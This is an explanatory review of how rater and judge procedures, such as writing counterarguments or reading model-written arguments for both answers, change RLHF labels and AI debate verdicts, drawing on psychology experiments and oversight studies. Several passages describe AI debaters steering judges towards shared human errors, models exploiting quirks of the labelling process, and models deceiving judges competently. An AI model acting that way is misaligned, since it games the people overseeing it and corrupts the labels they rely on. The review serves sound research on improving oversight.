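# Effects of rater procedures on human feedback labels and debate judgements

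## How a person's verdict becomes a training label

Human feedback labels record people's judgements about the outputs of AI systems, such as which of two answers to a question is better. Developers train AI models on these labels, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model until it produces the kind of output people prefer. Researchers have also proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. In both cases the training depends on people's decisions, which may be affected by what they did just beforehand, such as writing down an objection or discussing the case with someone else.

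A person who gives a verdict on an AI output is called a rater, or a judge if the output is a debate. Psychologists have studied for more than fifty years how the way a question is asked changes the answer, mostly using gambles, forecasts and other tasks unrelated to AI. There is less evidence from raters and judges, and it is newer.

### One comparison, from screen to model

A user asks a language model to explain a tax rule, for example, and the model writes two answers, A and B. A rater reads both and gives a verdict by picking A. The developer stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected answers, and this stored verdict is a label. The developer then uses thousands of labels to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The language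 model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. No person needs to read these answers because the reward model scores them instead of a rater, so anything that influenced the verdicts also influences a much larger number of scores.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this sequence to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and, to save time, had each rater rank between four and nine answers at once, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. They put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final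 evaluation. The same pair of answers might therefore have received a different label if the developer had asked raters a different question.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

P is the probability that a rater picks A over B. r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues, likens this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

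The formula assumes, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, that each answer has a hidden positive strength and that A's chance of winning is A's strength divided by the sum of A's and B's strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score, the sigmoid formula follows. To fit the scores, the training algorithm penalizes the reward model for each label by minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's verdict. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer's score is one point ahead and 1.31 if it is one point behind. When many raters see the same pair, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B. If 70 out of 100 raters pick A, the gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

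Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy derived from comparisons, not an absolute measure of quality. The formula also has no term for how the rater reached the verdict, so a choice made after ten seconds and one made after an hour of argument enter the data in the same form. A rater's doubt is recorded only if the developer provides a way to record it. Christiano and colleagues, for example, counted a tie as half a vote for each side and excluded any pair that the rater could not compare.

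### Debate and consultancy

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as a game between two AI systems. Each defends a different answer to the same question, rebuts the other and points out things the judge might miss. A person then reads the transcript and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, a user asks where to go on holiday, and one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali side replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, so even a judge who knew nothing about passport services can now choose.

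The judge's verdict decides which answer wins. It also serves as a training label because it rewards one debater at the other's expense, and over many games both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving and Askell hope that the best way to win is to tell the truth. When researchers already know the right answer, they can also use the verdicts to measure how often debate leads judges to it.

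In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge decides whether to accept it. If developers train on the verdict, they reward the consultant when the judge accepts its answer. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison for debate. They give judges the same questions under both protocols and measure how much the opposing debater improves accuracy.

### What a step before the verdict can change

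An elicitation step is anything a protocol requires of the rater before the verdict, such as writing a counterargument or talking with other raters. A procedure effect is the difference the step makes to verdicts on the same items. To measure it, researchers randomly assign raters to work with or without the step. In an invented example, 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A when they only choose, and 55 of 100 prefer it when they first write an argument against their favourite, so the procedure effect is a drop of 15 percentage points. In a reward model that fits those verdicts, the gap between A's reward and B's shrinks from 0.85 to 0.20.

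Whether this is an improvement depends on the item. Some items, such as the sum of a column of figures, have a ground truth, a correct answer that people can know independently of the raters. For these items, a step can change accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Other items, such as two drafts of a condolence letter, may have no correct answer, and the step changes the preference itself. Much of RLHF deals with this second kind of item. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) notes that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when two outputs were similar. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four outputs, they agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

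A step can also change a judge's confidence without changing the choice. A judge who was 90 per cent sure of an answer may be only 60 per cent sure after reading an objection, and still pick it. The label will show this change only if it stores the judge's stated probability. Where there is ground truth, researchers can also check confidence against accuracy. About 80 per cent of the verdicts that judges give with 80 per cent confidence should be right. If a step lowers confidence equally for right and wrong verdicts, it does not make judges better at telling them apart.

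### Random noise and systematic error

Raters make mistakes, and developers usually respond by collecting more labels. This helps with random mistakes but not with systematic error, which biases labels in the same direction across raters or items. Suppose raters work independently. On plain questions, each picks the right answer with probability 0.7, and their mistakes have no common cause. On another set of questions, the wrong answer is more fluent, which lowers each rater's chance of being right to 0.4. The table shows how often a majority vote is right.

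| Raters per question | Random slips only | Shared lean towards the fluent answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

A reward model learns the same pattern. The right answer scores 0.85 points higher on the plain questions and about 0.41 points lower on the others. Collecting more labels makes these estimates more precise but doesn't correct the wrong one. Agreement among raters isn't much of a safeguard either, because raters who share a mistake also agree with each other.

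Training makes the second kind of error, where raters are consistently wrong, more harmful than its frequency suggests. Ziegler and colleagues point out that training on raters' labels rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process, and that an evaluation by the same raters will not expose this. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that asking more often can correct for noisy answers in debate, but consistent errors call for different questions. People might be wrong on only a small fraction of the questions they normally meet, and skilled debaters could still steer most debates towards those questions. A step that removes or introduces a shared bias would therefore matter more than its effect on an average question suggests.

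### Preferences that form while people answer

A rater's verdict can be wrong only if there is a right answer, and for many comparisons it isn't clear that there is one. Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, which means that how a person ranks two options does not depend on how they are asked. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed decades of experiments that contradict this. He concluded that people often don't recall a preference they already hold, but form one as they answer, based on whatever the question makes prominent. He calls this a constructed preference. To illustrate, he borrows an example of three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence mostly supports the third umpire's view.

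The classic demonstration is *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). Students saw pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance to win 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance to lose 1 dollar, while the long shot offered a 33 per cent chance to win 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance to lose 2 dollars. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone with a settled preference should ask more for the bet they chose. Yet 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students reported preferences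 just as strong for the choices they later contradicted as for the others, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then tested 14 students one at a time, let them play the bets for money, reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. These students still priced the long shot higher in 56 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. The researchers also interviewed a participant who had picked the same safe bet three times and priced it at 400 points each time, while pricing the bet he had turned down at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When choosing, people have no such starting point and give the odds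 more weight.

Slovic recounts how Grether and Plott designed a study in 1979 to discredit the effect, with special incentives and a long list of controls, and found it again. Later researchers eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The effect also occurs outside betting. In a study of road safety, 67 per cent of people who chose directly between two programmes took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

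None of these people judged AI outputs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to raters in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In two existing datasets, they found that the same people gave conflicting scores to near-identical material. They expect raters to have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better, and they see the problem in ambiguous or value-laden comparisons. This distinction seems right, and it limits what a procedure effect can prove. Slovic observes that calling the long shot "overpriced" does not make the choice the true preference and the price the mistake. Similarly, if raters change their verdicts after writing a counterargument, comparing them with raters who didn't write one measures the change. Deciding which verdicts a developer should train on requires some further standard.

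### Why Irving and Askell asked for experiments on people

Irving and Askell argue that people can't always answer questions about their values accurately, because they have biases and limited knowledge, and some questions take more thought than anyone can give them. If people could, the only uncertainty left in alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do reliably what people want, would be in the machine learning. Irving and Askell therefore expected some ways of asking to produce better answers than others. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which announced their paper, gives an example from psychology in which how wrong people judge an action to be can depend on whether the question contains the word "morally".

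Irving and Askell thought that a direct question mostly elicits fast, intuitive judgement. They wanted to combine this with slow, deliberate judgement, for instance by asking which answer a person prefers in light of a particular argument. Slow judgement might let people notice a bias once someone points it out, follow reasoning they could not have produced themselves, and check a fact they would not have known to look for. The ideal is what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, here the answer a person would give with all relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Debate is an attempt to approximate it. Irving and Askell were cautious about the ideal, since real moral judgement is messy and may not contain a rational core that would remain once its errors were removed. Constructed preferences add to this concern, because on some questions longer thought may create a new preference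 instead of improving the old one.

They also saw that debate could make matters worse. Debaters would be pushed towards honesty if judges corrected their biases once exposed, but would learn to play to those biases if judges enjoyed having them confirmed. They suggested, only as an intuition, that debate might work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it. Nobody knew which side of the threshold people were on, and machine-learning theory could not settle the question.

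AI systems in 2019 could not hold such debates in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. Their informal trials showed how much the set-up could matter. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the dishonest debater after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judges ask questions, and every judge identified the honest debater. But the question was also different and there were only a handful of judges, so whether letting judges ask questions improves their verdicts is still a hypothesis.

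A proper test is harder to build. The experimenters must know the right answer and the judge must not. The debaters must also be good at lying, or the honest side will win for reasons that would not hold against a capable AI. But debate is meant for questions with no answer key. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions that have one and working towards harder ones. They also wanted to find out whether a person who judges well in one domain judges well in another.

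## Writing counterarguments before judging

Asking raters what might be wrong with a verdict is a simple way to slow it down. Suppose a rater has read two explanations of a tax rule and prefers explanation A. Before recording that choice, the rater writes down the best reason to think A is worse. Psychologists call an instruction to think of reasons why one's current view might be wrong "consider-the-opposite". They have tried it since the 1970s on trivia questions, court cases, sports predictions and military history.

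Writing a counterargument could help a rater who favors response A notice something new, such as that A quotes last year's tax threshold. It could also change how the rater interprets something already noticed, so that A's confident tone seems less like expertise. Or the rater might still pick A but feel less sure. The participants in the experiments described here were not judging AI outputs.

### Reasons against a chosen answer

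People are often too sure of their answers. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) cites studies in which answers given with 90 per cent confidence were right only about 75 per cent of the time. Koriat and his co-authors suspected that people lean towards an answer and then mostly notice what supports it. They gave 73 paid volunteers two-answer general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first set of questions, each volunteer just chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50 to 100 per cent, that it was right. For another ten questions, the volunteers had to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rate the strength of each reason, before choosing. This took about three minutes per question.

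In a further experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer, wrote only one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. One group wrote a reason supporting their choice, another wrote a reason against it, and the rest wrote one of each. The table compares each group's results with and without the writing task. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers.

| Reasons written | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
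|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 |
| One supporting the choice | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 |
| One against the choice | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 |

Listing every reason reduced overconfidence by more than two thirds. The fall in confidence was statistically significant, but the rise in correct answers was not. Writing one supporting reason made almost no difference, probably because people think of one anyway. The small difference is also evidence against the idea that any extra effort would have helped.

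Writing a single contrary reason significantly improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often answers at each probability were right. But the changes in overconfidence and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, so the result is weaker than people sometimes suggest. Contrary reasons were also hard to write. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in the group asked for them for writing only or mostly supporting reasons, although the calibration result held when they were included.

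Koriat and colleagues had expected that writing one supporting and one contrary reason would also improve calibration, but it did not reliably do so. The contrary reasons in that group often just qualified the supporting ones. Another 44 volunteers wrote a reason for each answer before choosing one, and their calibration didn't improve either. A rating form with one box for strengths and one for weaknesses might therefore improve raters' calibration less than a form that asks only for a weakness.

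It is less clear whether the volunteers learned which of their answers to doubt. When they listed all their reasons, their confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason they gave for it (a correlation of 0.66), but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason for the other answer (0.00). Koriat and colleagues infer that having to write contrary reasons lowered confidence in general, but that people still relied on supporting reasons to decide how sure to be about a particular question. A measure of how well stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.009 to 0.018, but this change was not statistically significant.

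### Reading the evidence both ways

Counterarguments can also change how people assess evidence they are given. Charles Lord and colleagues had found that people with strong views on the death penalty became more extreme after reading evidence about it, even evidence for the other side. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested two instructions to participants that might prevent this (described in Stafford, 2017, *How to overcome bias*). The first was to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. The second was to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

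Participants told to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought the evidence favoured their own side. Participants who imagined the opposite result neither rated studies on their own side more highly nor became more extreme in their views. Lord and colleagues found a similar advantage for considering the opposite in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the difference, since the instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the researchers wanted.

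In 1995, Schuette and Fazio told participants that the researchers would compare their judgements with those of experts, and that they might have to justify their judgements to other participants. This removed the bias without a consider-the-opposite instruction, which complicates Stafford's conclusion that people want to find the truth and lack only a method. Stronger motivation can therefore help, even if a request to be fair isn't enough. Guidelines that ask raters to be impartial are closer to that request than to Schuette and Fazio's instructions.

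### Alternatives other than the opposite

A person's first view doesn't always have a single opposite. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Hirt and Markman tested whether considering any other possibility would reduce bias. They first created a bias by asking people to explain why something might be true, which tends to make it seem more likely. In their first study, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, in material that contained no link between taking risks and doing the job well. Students then rated the link on a 13-point scale, where 7 meant no link and higher numbers meant that risk-takers did better. Ratings averaged 10.1 among students who had explained why risk-takers would succeed, 5.9 among those who had explained why risk-takers would fail, and 8.2 among those with nothing to explain.

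Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their average ratings ranged from 8.2 to 8.9 across the pairs. Explaining why there might be no link worked as well as explaining the opposite link. These students were as confident in their ratings as everyone else, so they hadn't just become confused and chosen the middle of the scale.

Hirt and Markman studied 548 students using a fictional football match. Having students explain a convincing win by one team and then a narrow win by the same team also removed the bias. Yet these students still remembered a larger share of facts favouring that team than students who had explained nothing. A second explanation can therefore change a judgement without changing which facts come to mind.

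The third study, with 115 baseball fans, found a limit. The fans explained why the Montreal Expos might win their division, and some then explained why another team might win. They then estimated the Expos' chances.

| What the fans explained | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos win only | 69% |
| Expos win, then Cardinals win | 45% |
| Expos win, then Cubs win | 51% |
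| Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| Expos win, then Marlins win | 64% |

The Florida Marlins were a new team that almost nobody expected to win, and explaining how they might do so barely reduced the bias. Explaining a plausible alternative had a wider effect. Fans who explained how the Cardinals or Cubs might win also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher than fans who had explained only an Expos win, although neither group had been asked to explain a Phillies win. Hirt and Markman conclude that considering one believable alternative prompts people to think of others.

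In each study, however, the second explanation only returned people to about the same position as those who had explained nothing. It corrected a bias that the researchers had created, so a rater who starts with no preference between two answers may benefit less.

### Litigants who list their own weaknesses

People who have a stake in a case are biased about it. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) studied 49 pairs of MBA students who played the two sides of a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of material and predicted what a real judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and the outcome counted towards their course grades. In 23 of the pairs, both students first read that litigants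 often overlook weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

Plaintiffs predicted awards that were on average $21,783 higher than defendants predicted without the list, and $4,676 higher with it. The share of pairs that settled rose from 65 to 96 per cent, and average legal costs fell from $27,308 to $13,478. The instructions included a warning about bias as well as the writing task, but in earlier research by two of the same researchers, telling litigants about the bias had no effect. Those litigants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

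The students who listed weaknesses still disagreed with their opponents, but defendants were about as likely as plaintiffs to predict the higher award. Listing weaknesses therefore reduced a systematic error but left plenty of individual variation. If a developer can average over many raters, reducing systematic error is more useful than reducing individual variation. The gap between opponents' predictions does not show whether the predictions were closer to the judge's actual award of $30,560, because two litigants can agree and both be wrong.

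The benefit found for students may not extend to people predicting the outcomes of their own cases. *Cognitive errors in ligation*, a guest post on the dispute resolution blog Disputing, describes a study of litigation goals in which considering a case's weaknesses did not improve calibration.

### When counterarguments are hard to find

Research on hindsight bias suggests that writing ten counterarguments is not better than writing one. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that one could have predicted it. A common remedy is to consider how things might have gone differently, and *Hindsight bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review, concludes that considering alternative causal explanations can reduce the bias.

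Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), varied how many alternatives people had to produce. In the second of two experiments, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read the account without an ending, while others learned that one side had won. Students who knew the result estimated how likely they would have thought it beforehand, some after listing either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

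| What students knew and wrote | Average probability of the reported result |
|---|---|
| No result given | 48% |
| Result given, nothing listed | 58% |
| Result given, asked for two alternatives | 54% |
| Result given, asked for ten alternatives | 68% |

Asking for ten alternatives made the hindsight bias worse. These students produced 8.8 on average, so they had more arguments against the result in mind but still found it more likely. In the other experiment, 56 students estimated the chance that the losing side could have won. The estimates averaged 45 per cent when students were asked for two ways this could have happened and 24 per cent when they were asked for ten. The evidence that asking for two alternatives helps is weaker, because the difference between 54 and 58 per cent in the table was not statistically significant.

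Sanna and colleagues think the students treated difficulty as information. A student who struggles to find a tenth way for the Gurkhas to win may conclude that few exist. In an earlier experiment by Schwarz and others, people rated themselves as less assertive after recalling 12 examples of their assertive behaviour than after recalling six, because finding 12 was hard. The effect reversed when people could blame the difficulty on background music.

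Another possible explanation is that people run out of good arguments, and the weaker ones that follow make the case look bad. A follow-up experiment, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. People listed four or 12 other ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have ended. The longer list increased hindsight bias, except when people attributed the difficulty of listing alternatives to their own lack of knowledge, in which case the trend reversed. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering alternatives also found the known result more likely than people who did not, which suggests that a feeling of effort can have the same effect without a longer list.

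On this account, arguments in favour of a view should also be less convincing when they are hard to think of. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) propose that thinking of 12 ways to fail has the same effect as thinking of three ways to succeed. Nestler (2010), in *Belief perseverance*, found this pattern when an experimenter told people about an outcome and later withdrew the report. Listing many reasons for the outcome left people less convinced of it than listing few, while listing many reasons for an alternative made them hold on to the original report more firmly.

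The trivia experiment is compatible with this because it didn't set a quota. Calibration improved when Koriat and colleagues asked for every possible reason, but volunteers could stop when they had no more. They gave an average of 3.2 reasons per question, spread over four boxes. A form that requires one or two objections is safer than one that requires ten.

Difficulty in finding a counterargument can be informative. If answer A is plainly right, a rater should find it hard to argue against and may reasonably become more confident. Difficulty is most misleading when the rater struggles because the subject is unfamiliar. Someone without tax training may find no error in a wrong answer about tax and take that as evidence that the answer is right. It could help to tell raters that they may struggle to find an objection because they don't know the field, but this is an extrapolation from the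 hindsight experiments.

### Averaging a first and a second estimate

A counterargument can also produce a second answer to combine with the first. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) call this dialectical bootstrapping. A person makes an estimate, then assumes it was wrong and makes another on that assumption. The final answer is the average of the two, so the person doesn't have to decide which is better.

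The gain depends on whether the two estimates miss in the same direction. Suppose both are unbiased, meaning that they are neither too high nor too low on average, and equally accurate. Let e₁ and e₂ be their errors, σ² the mean squared error of each, and ρ the correlation between the errors. The error of the average is (e₁ + e₂)/2, so its mean squared error is:

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4 = σ² × (1 + ρ)/2

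If the person repeats the first estimate, ρ is 1 and averaging does not reduce the error. If thinking again in the ordinary way gives ρ = 0.8, averaging reduces the mean squared error by 10 per cent. If assuming the first estimate was wrong lowers ρ to 0.4, the reduction is 30 per cent. Two independent people of the same ability would have ρ = 0, and averaging their estimates would halve the mean squared error.

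The second estimate may well be less accurate, since the person made it by setting aside their best guess. The average can still be more accurate than the first estimate if the errors are different enough. With ρ = 0.4, averaging helps as long as the typical error of the second estimate is less than about 38 per cent larger than that of the first. With ρ = 0.8, the limit is about 11 per cent. A counterargument is therefore useful here if it brings in different considerations, even when they lead to a slightly worse answer.

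Averaging a rater's two estimates doesn't remove systematic error, and neither does collecting more labels. If a rater counting the factual mistakes in an AI answer always misses two because they concern an unfamiliar subject, both estimates and their average will be too low by two. The method also needs numbers, because picking A and then B gives no useful average. A rater could instead give A an 80 per cent chance of being better, reconsider and say 50 per cent, and record the average of 65 per cent.

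### What carries over to comparing two AI answers

The trivia experiment most resembles the usual rating task because people chose between two answers. Its clearest effect was on confidence, and the gains in accuracy could have been due to chance. A label that records only the rater's choice would therefore miss most of the effect that Koriat and colleagues established.

Writing a counterargument could help raters more or less than it helped trivia players. Trivia players had to search their memories, whereas a rater has two texts to examine and may be able to check a claim. Looking for a flaw in A might turn up a real mistake, which could improve accuracy more than searching memory did. But exactly one of the trivia answers was right, so a reason against one was a reason for the other. Two AI answers can share a flaw, so a rater who objects that A cites no source has no reason to switch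 to B if B cites none either. The instruction should therefore have raters explain why B might be better than A, not only what is wrong with A.

The death-penalty experiment is most relevant when the rater already has an opinion about the subject. Someone comparing two answers about gun control could consider whether they would find the evidence in answer A equally convincing if it supported the other side. There is less reason to expect a benefit when the rater has no opinion, as when comparing two summaries of a washing-machine manual. For items without a ground truth, we can't tell from these experiments whether a changed choice is better.

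A fair test on AI outputs would randomly assign raters to choose an answer immediately, write one reason for their preferred answer before choosing, or write one reason against it before choosing. Because the two writing tasks take about the same effort, any difference between those groups would come from the direction of the argument. Some items should have known answers, and some of those should be difficult for the raters, because raters who look for objections to a wrong answer and find none could become more confident in it. A model could generate the objection instead, which would save raters the search, but its output would then determine which objection they consider.

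## Reading arguments for both answers before judging

A developer could have a language model write an argument for each answer and show both arguments to every rater before the verdict, instead of asking raters to write their own objections.

Reading arguments for both answers saves the rater the effort of looking for objections, but the rater no longer learns anything from how hard an objection is to find. A model told to argue against an answer will nearly always write something, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the rater has to judge how good the argument is.

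The arguments a rater reads influence what the rater considers. Suppose answer A about a tax rule gives last year's threshold, but the model's argument against A is only about its tone. The rater may then spend the available time on tone and not check the threshold. If the same model wrote both the answer and the argument against it, it may have missed the error both times.

### Early tests of arguments on both sides

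Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn exchanges of arguments did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write the arguments and recruited 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and tried to make them hard to check, so the workers were judging human-written claims rather than AI outputs.

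Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages per claim, and a third saw a short ChatGPT explanation of why each claim was true or false. ChatGPT reached the right conclusion for 78 per cent of the claims.

| What workers saw | Correct, all claims | Correct where ChatGPT was right | Correct where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
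| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

On average, the explanation was as useful as the passages, and workers read it in less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, workers did worse than chance. Researchers call this tendency to accept an AI system's mistaken answers over-reliance.

Another group saw ChatGPT's argument for the claim next to its argument against it. This significantly reduced over-reliance, but the workers were no more accurate than those who read the passages. The counterargument may not have caused the reduction, because this group never saw ChatGPT's verdict on the claim and so had less to defer to.

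The arguments also varied in quality. For example, one true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's argument against it was that people had discussed future missions, so more than one spacecraft must have visited.

*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged reviews with the help of a model's predictions. Those who read an argument for the prediction and one against it agreed with the model less often than those who read only the supporting argument, both overall and on eight reviews that the model had misjudged. They were not significantly less accurate.

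### When raters know the model is usually right

In many consultancy experiments, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a rater who always believes the consultant is also wrong half the time. Real raters, however, often know the model's own answer and have good reason to think it is probably right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether reading arguments for both answers helps raters in that more realistic situation.

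The 192 participants, recruited online, each got four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so most people knew little about them. The model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time, but not always.

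For each question, people first gave a probability for each answer. Half of them then got a model-written argument for each answer and a warning that at least one of the two must contain a mistake. Everyone then questioned the model in an open conversation, without outside sources, and gave their probabilities again. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

Recchia and colleagues say in their introduction to the experiment that a version of GPT-4 wrote the arguments, but in their detailed account of the materials they say it was ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT 3.5 is more likely, since people also talked to a version of GPT-3.5 and the researchers say they chose the questions to suit that model. Both models date from 2023, so the effects may differ in size with current models.

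| | Arguments for both answers | No arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73% | 69% |
| Average move towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The difference in accuracy between people who read the arguments and people who did not was small enough to be due to chance. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who did not read the arguments did significantly worse than the model, while those who read them did not do significantly worse. This is only weak evidence that the arguments helped, because the two groups did not differ reliably from each other. Telling some people about a possible £6 bonus made no difference either.

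People who read the arguments did move less towards the model's answer. Such moves can be measured in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid function used in reward models. A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 75 per cent has 1.10 and 90 per cent has 2.20. On this scale, a move from 90 to 99 per cent is much larger than one from 50 to 59 per cent. Someone who began at 50 per cent would end at 74 per cent after a move of 1.07, and at 83 per cent after a move of 1.60.

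Moving less towards the model's answer improves accuracy only when that answer is wrong. Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the questions it got right. If the entire four-point difference came from the quarter of questions where the model was wrong, it would amount to about 16 points on those questions. The accuracy finding comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not committed to in advance, and such analyses are more likely to pick up chance patterns.

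The researchers had expected the arguments to widen the difference between how far people moved towards right and wrong model answers, but a test planned in advance found no significant sign of this. Overall, people moved further when the model was right (1.51) than when it was wrong (0.80). The arguments seem to have made people more cautious without clearly improving their sense of when caution was needed. Koriat and colleagues saw something similar when trivia players wrote their own reasons against their answers.

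Some of the successes also had little to do with catching mistakes. People gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 conversations where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of these 72, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer by combining its replies to different questions. The rest involved slips, prior knowledge, a broken rule or no useful information. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceived people competently, or one whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

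### Better choices and worse probabilities

The Brier score measures the quality of stated probabilities. In its simplest form, it is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that a judge gives to an answer, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who gives a right answer 90 per cent scores 0.01, and someone who gives a wrong answer 90 per cent scores 0.81. Always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. Both groups scored worse than that, so Recchia and colleagues may have used another common version, which adds up the errors for both answers and gives 0.5 for always saying 50 per cent. The group without arguments did better on either scale.

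People who were at least as accurate gave worse probabilities, which can happen when they doubt too many correct answers. For example, a judge might give every model answer a 75 per cent chance of being right, then read some counterarguments and lower a few of these to 40 per cent. The judge's score on each of those answers improves from 0.56 to 0.16 if the model is wrong, but worsens from 0.06 to 0.36 if it is right. The judge's overall score therefore improves only if the model is wrong on more than 42.5 per cent of the doubted answers. The model was wrong on 25 per cent of all answers in this experiment, so such a judge would have to pick out wrong answers much better than chance.

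Recchia and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. People who did not read the arguments trusted the model more, and it was usually right. The researchers warn that the difference may not appear with a less accurate model.

The value of this step to a developer depends on what the labels record and how they will be used. Raters who defer to the model repeat its mistakes, so their errors are systematic. Raters who sometimes doubt a right answer also make errors, but a majority vote can remove some of these if they doubt different answers. If reading arguments for both answers improves accuracy where the model is wrong, it could be worth doing for labels that record only a choice, even if average accuracy does not rise. If the labels record probabilities and the model is usually right, this experiment is a reason not to show raters both arguments.

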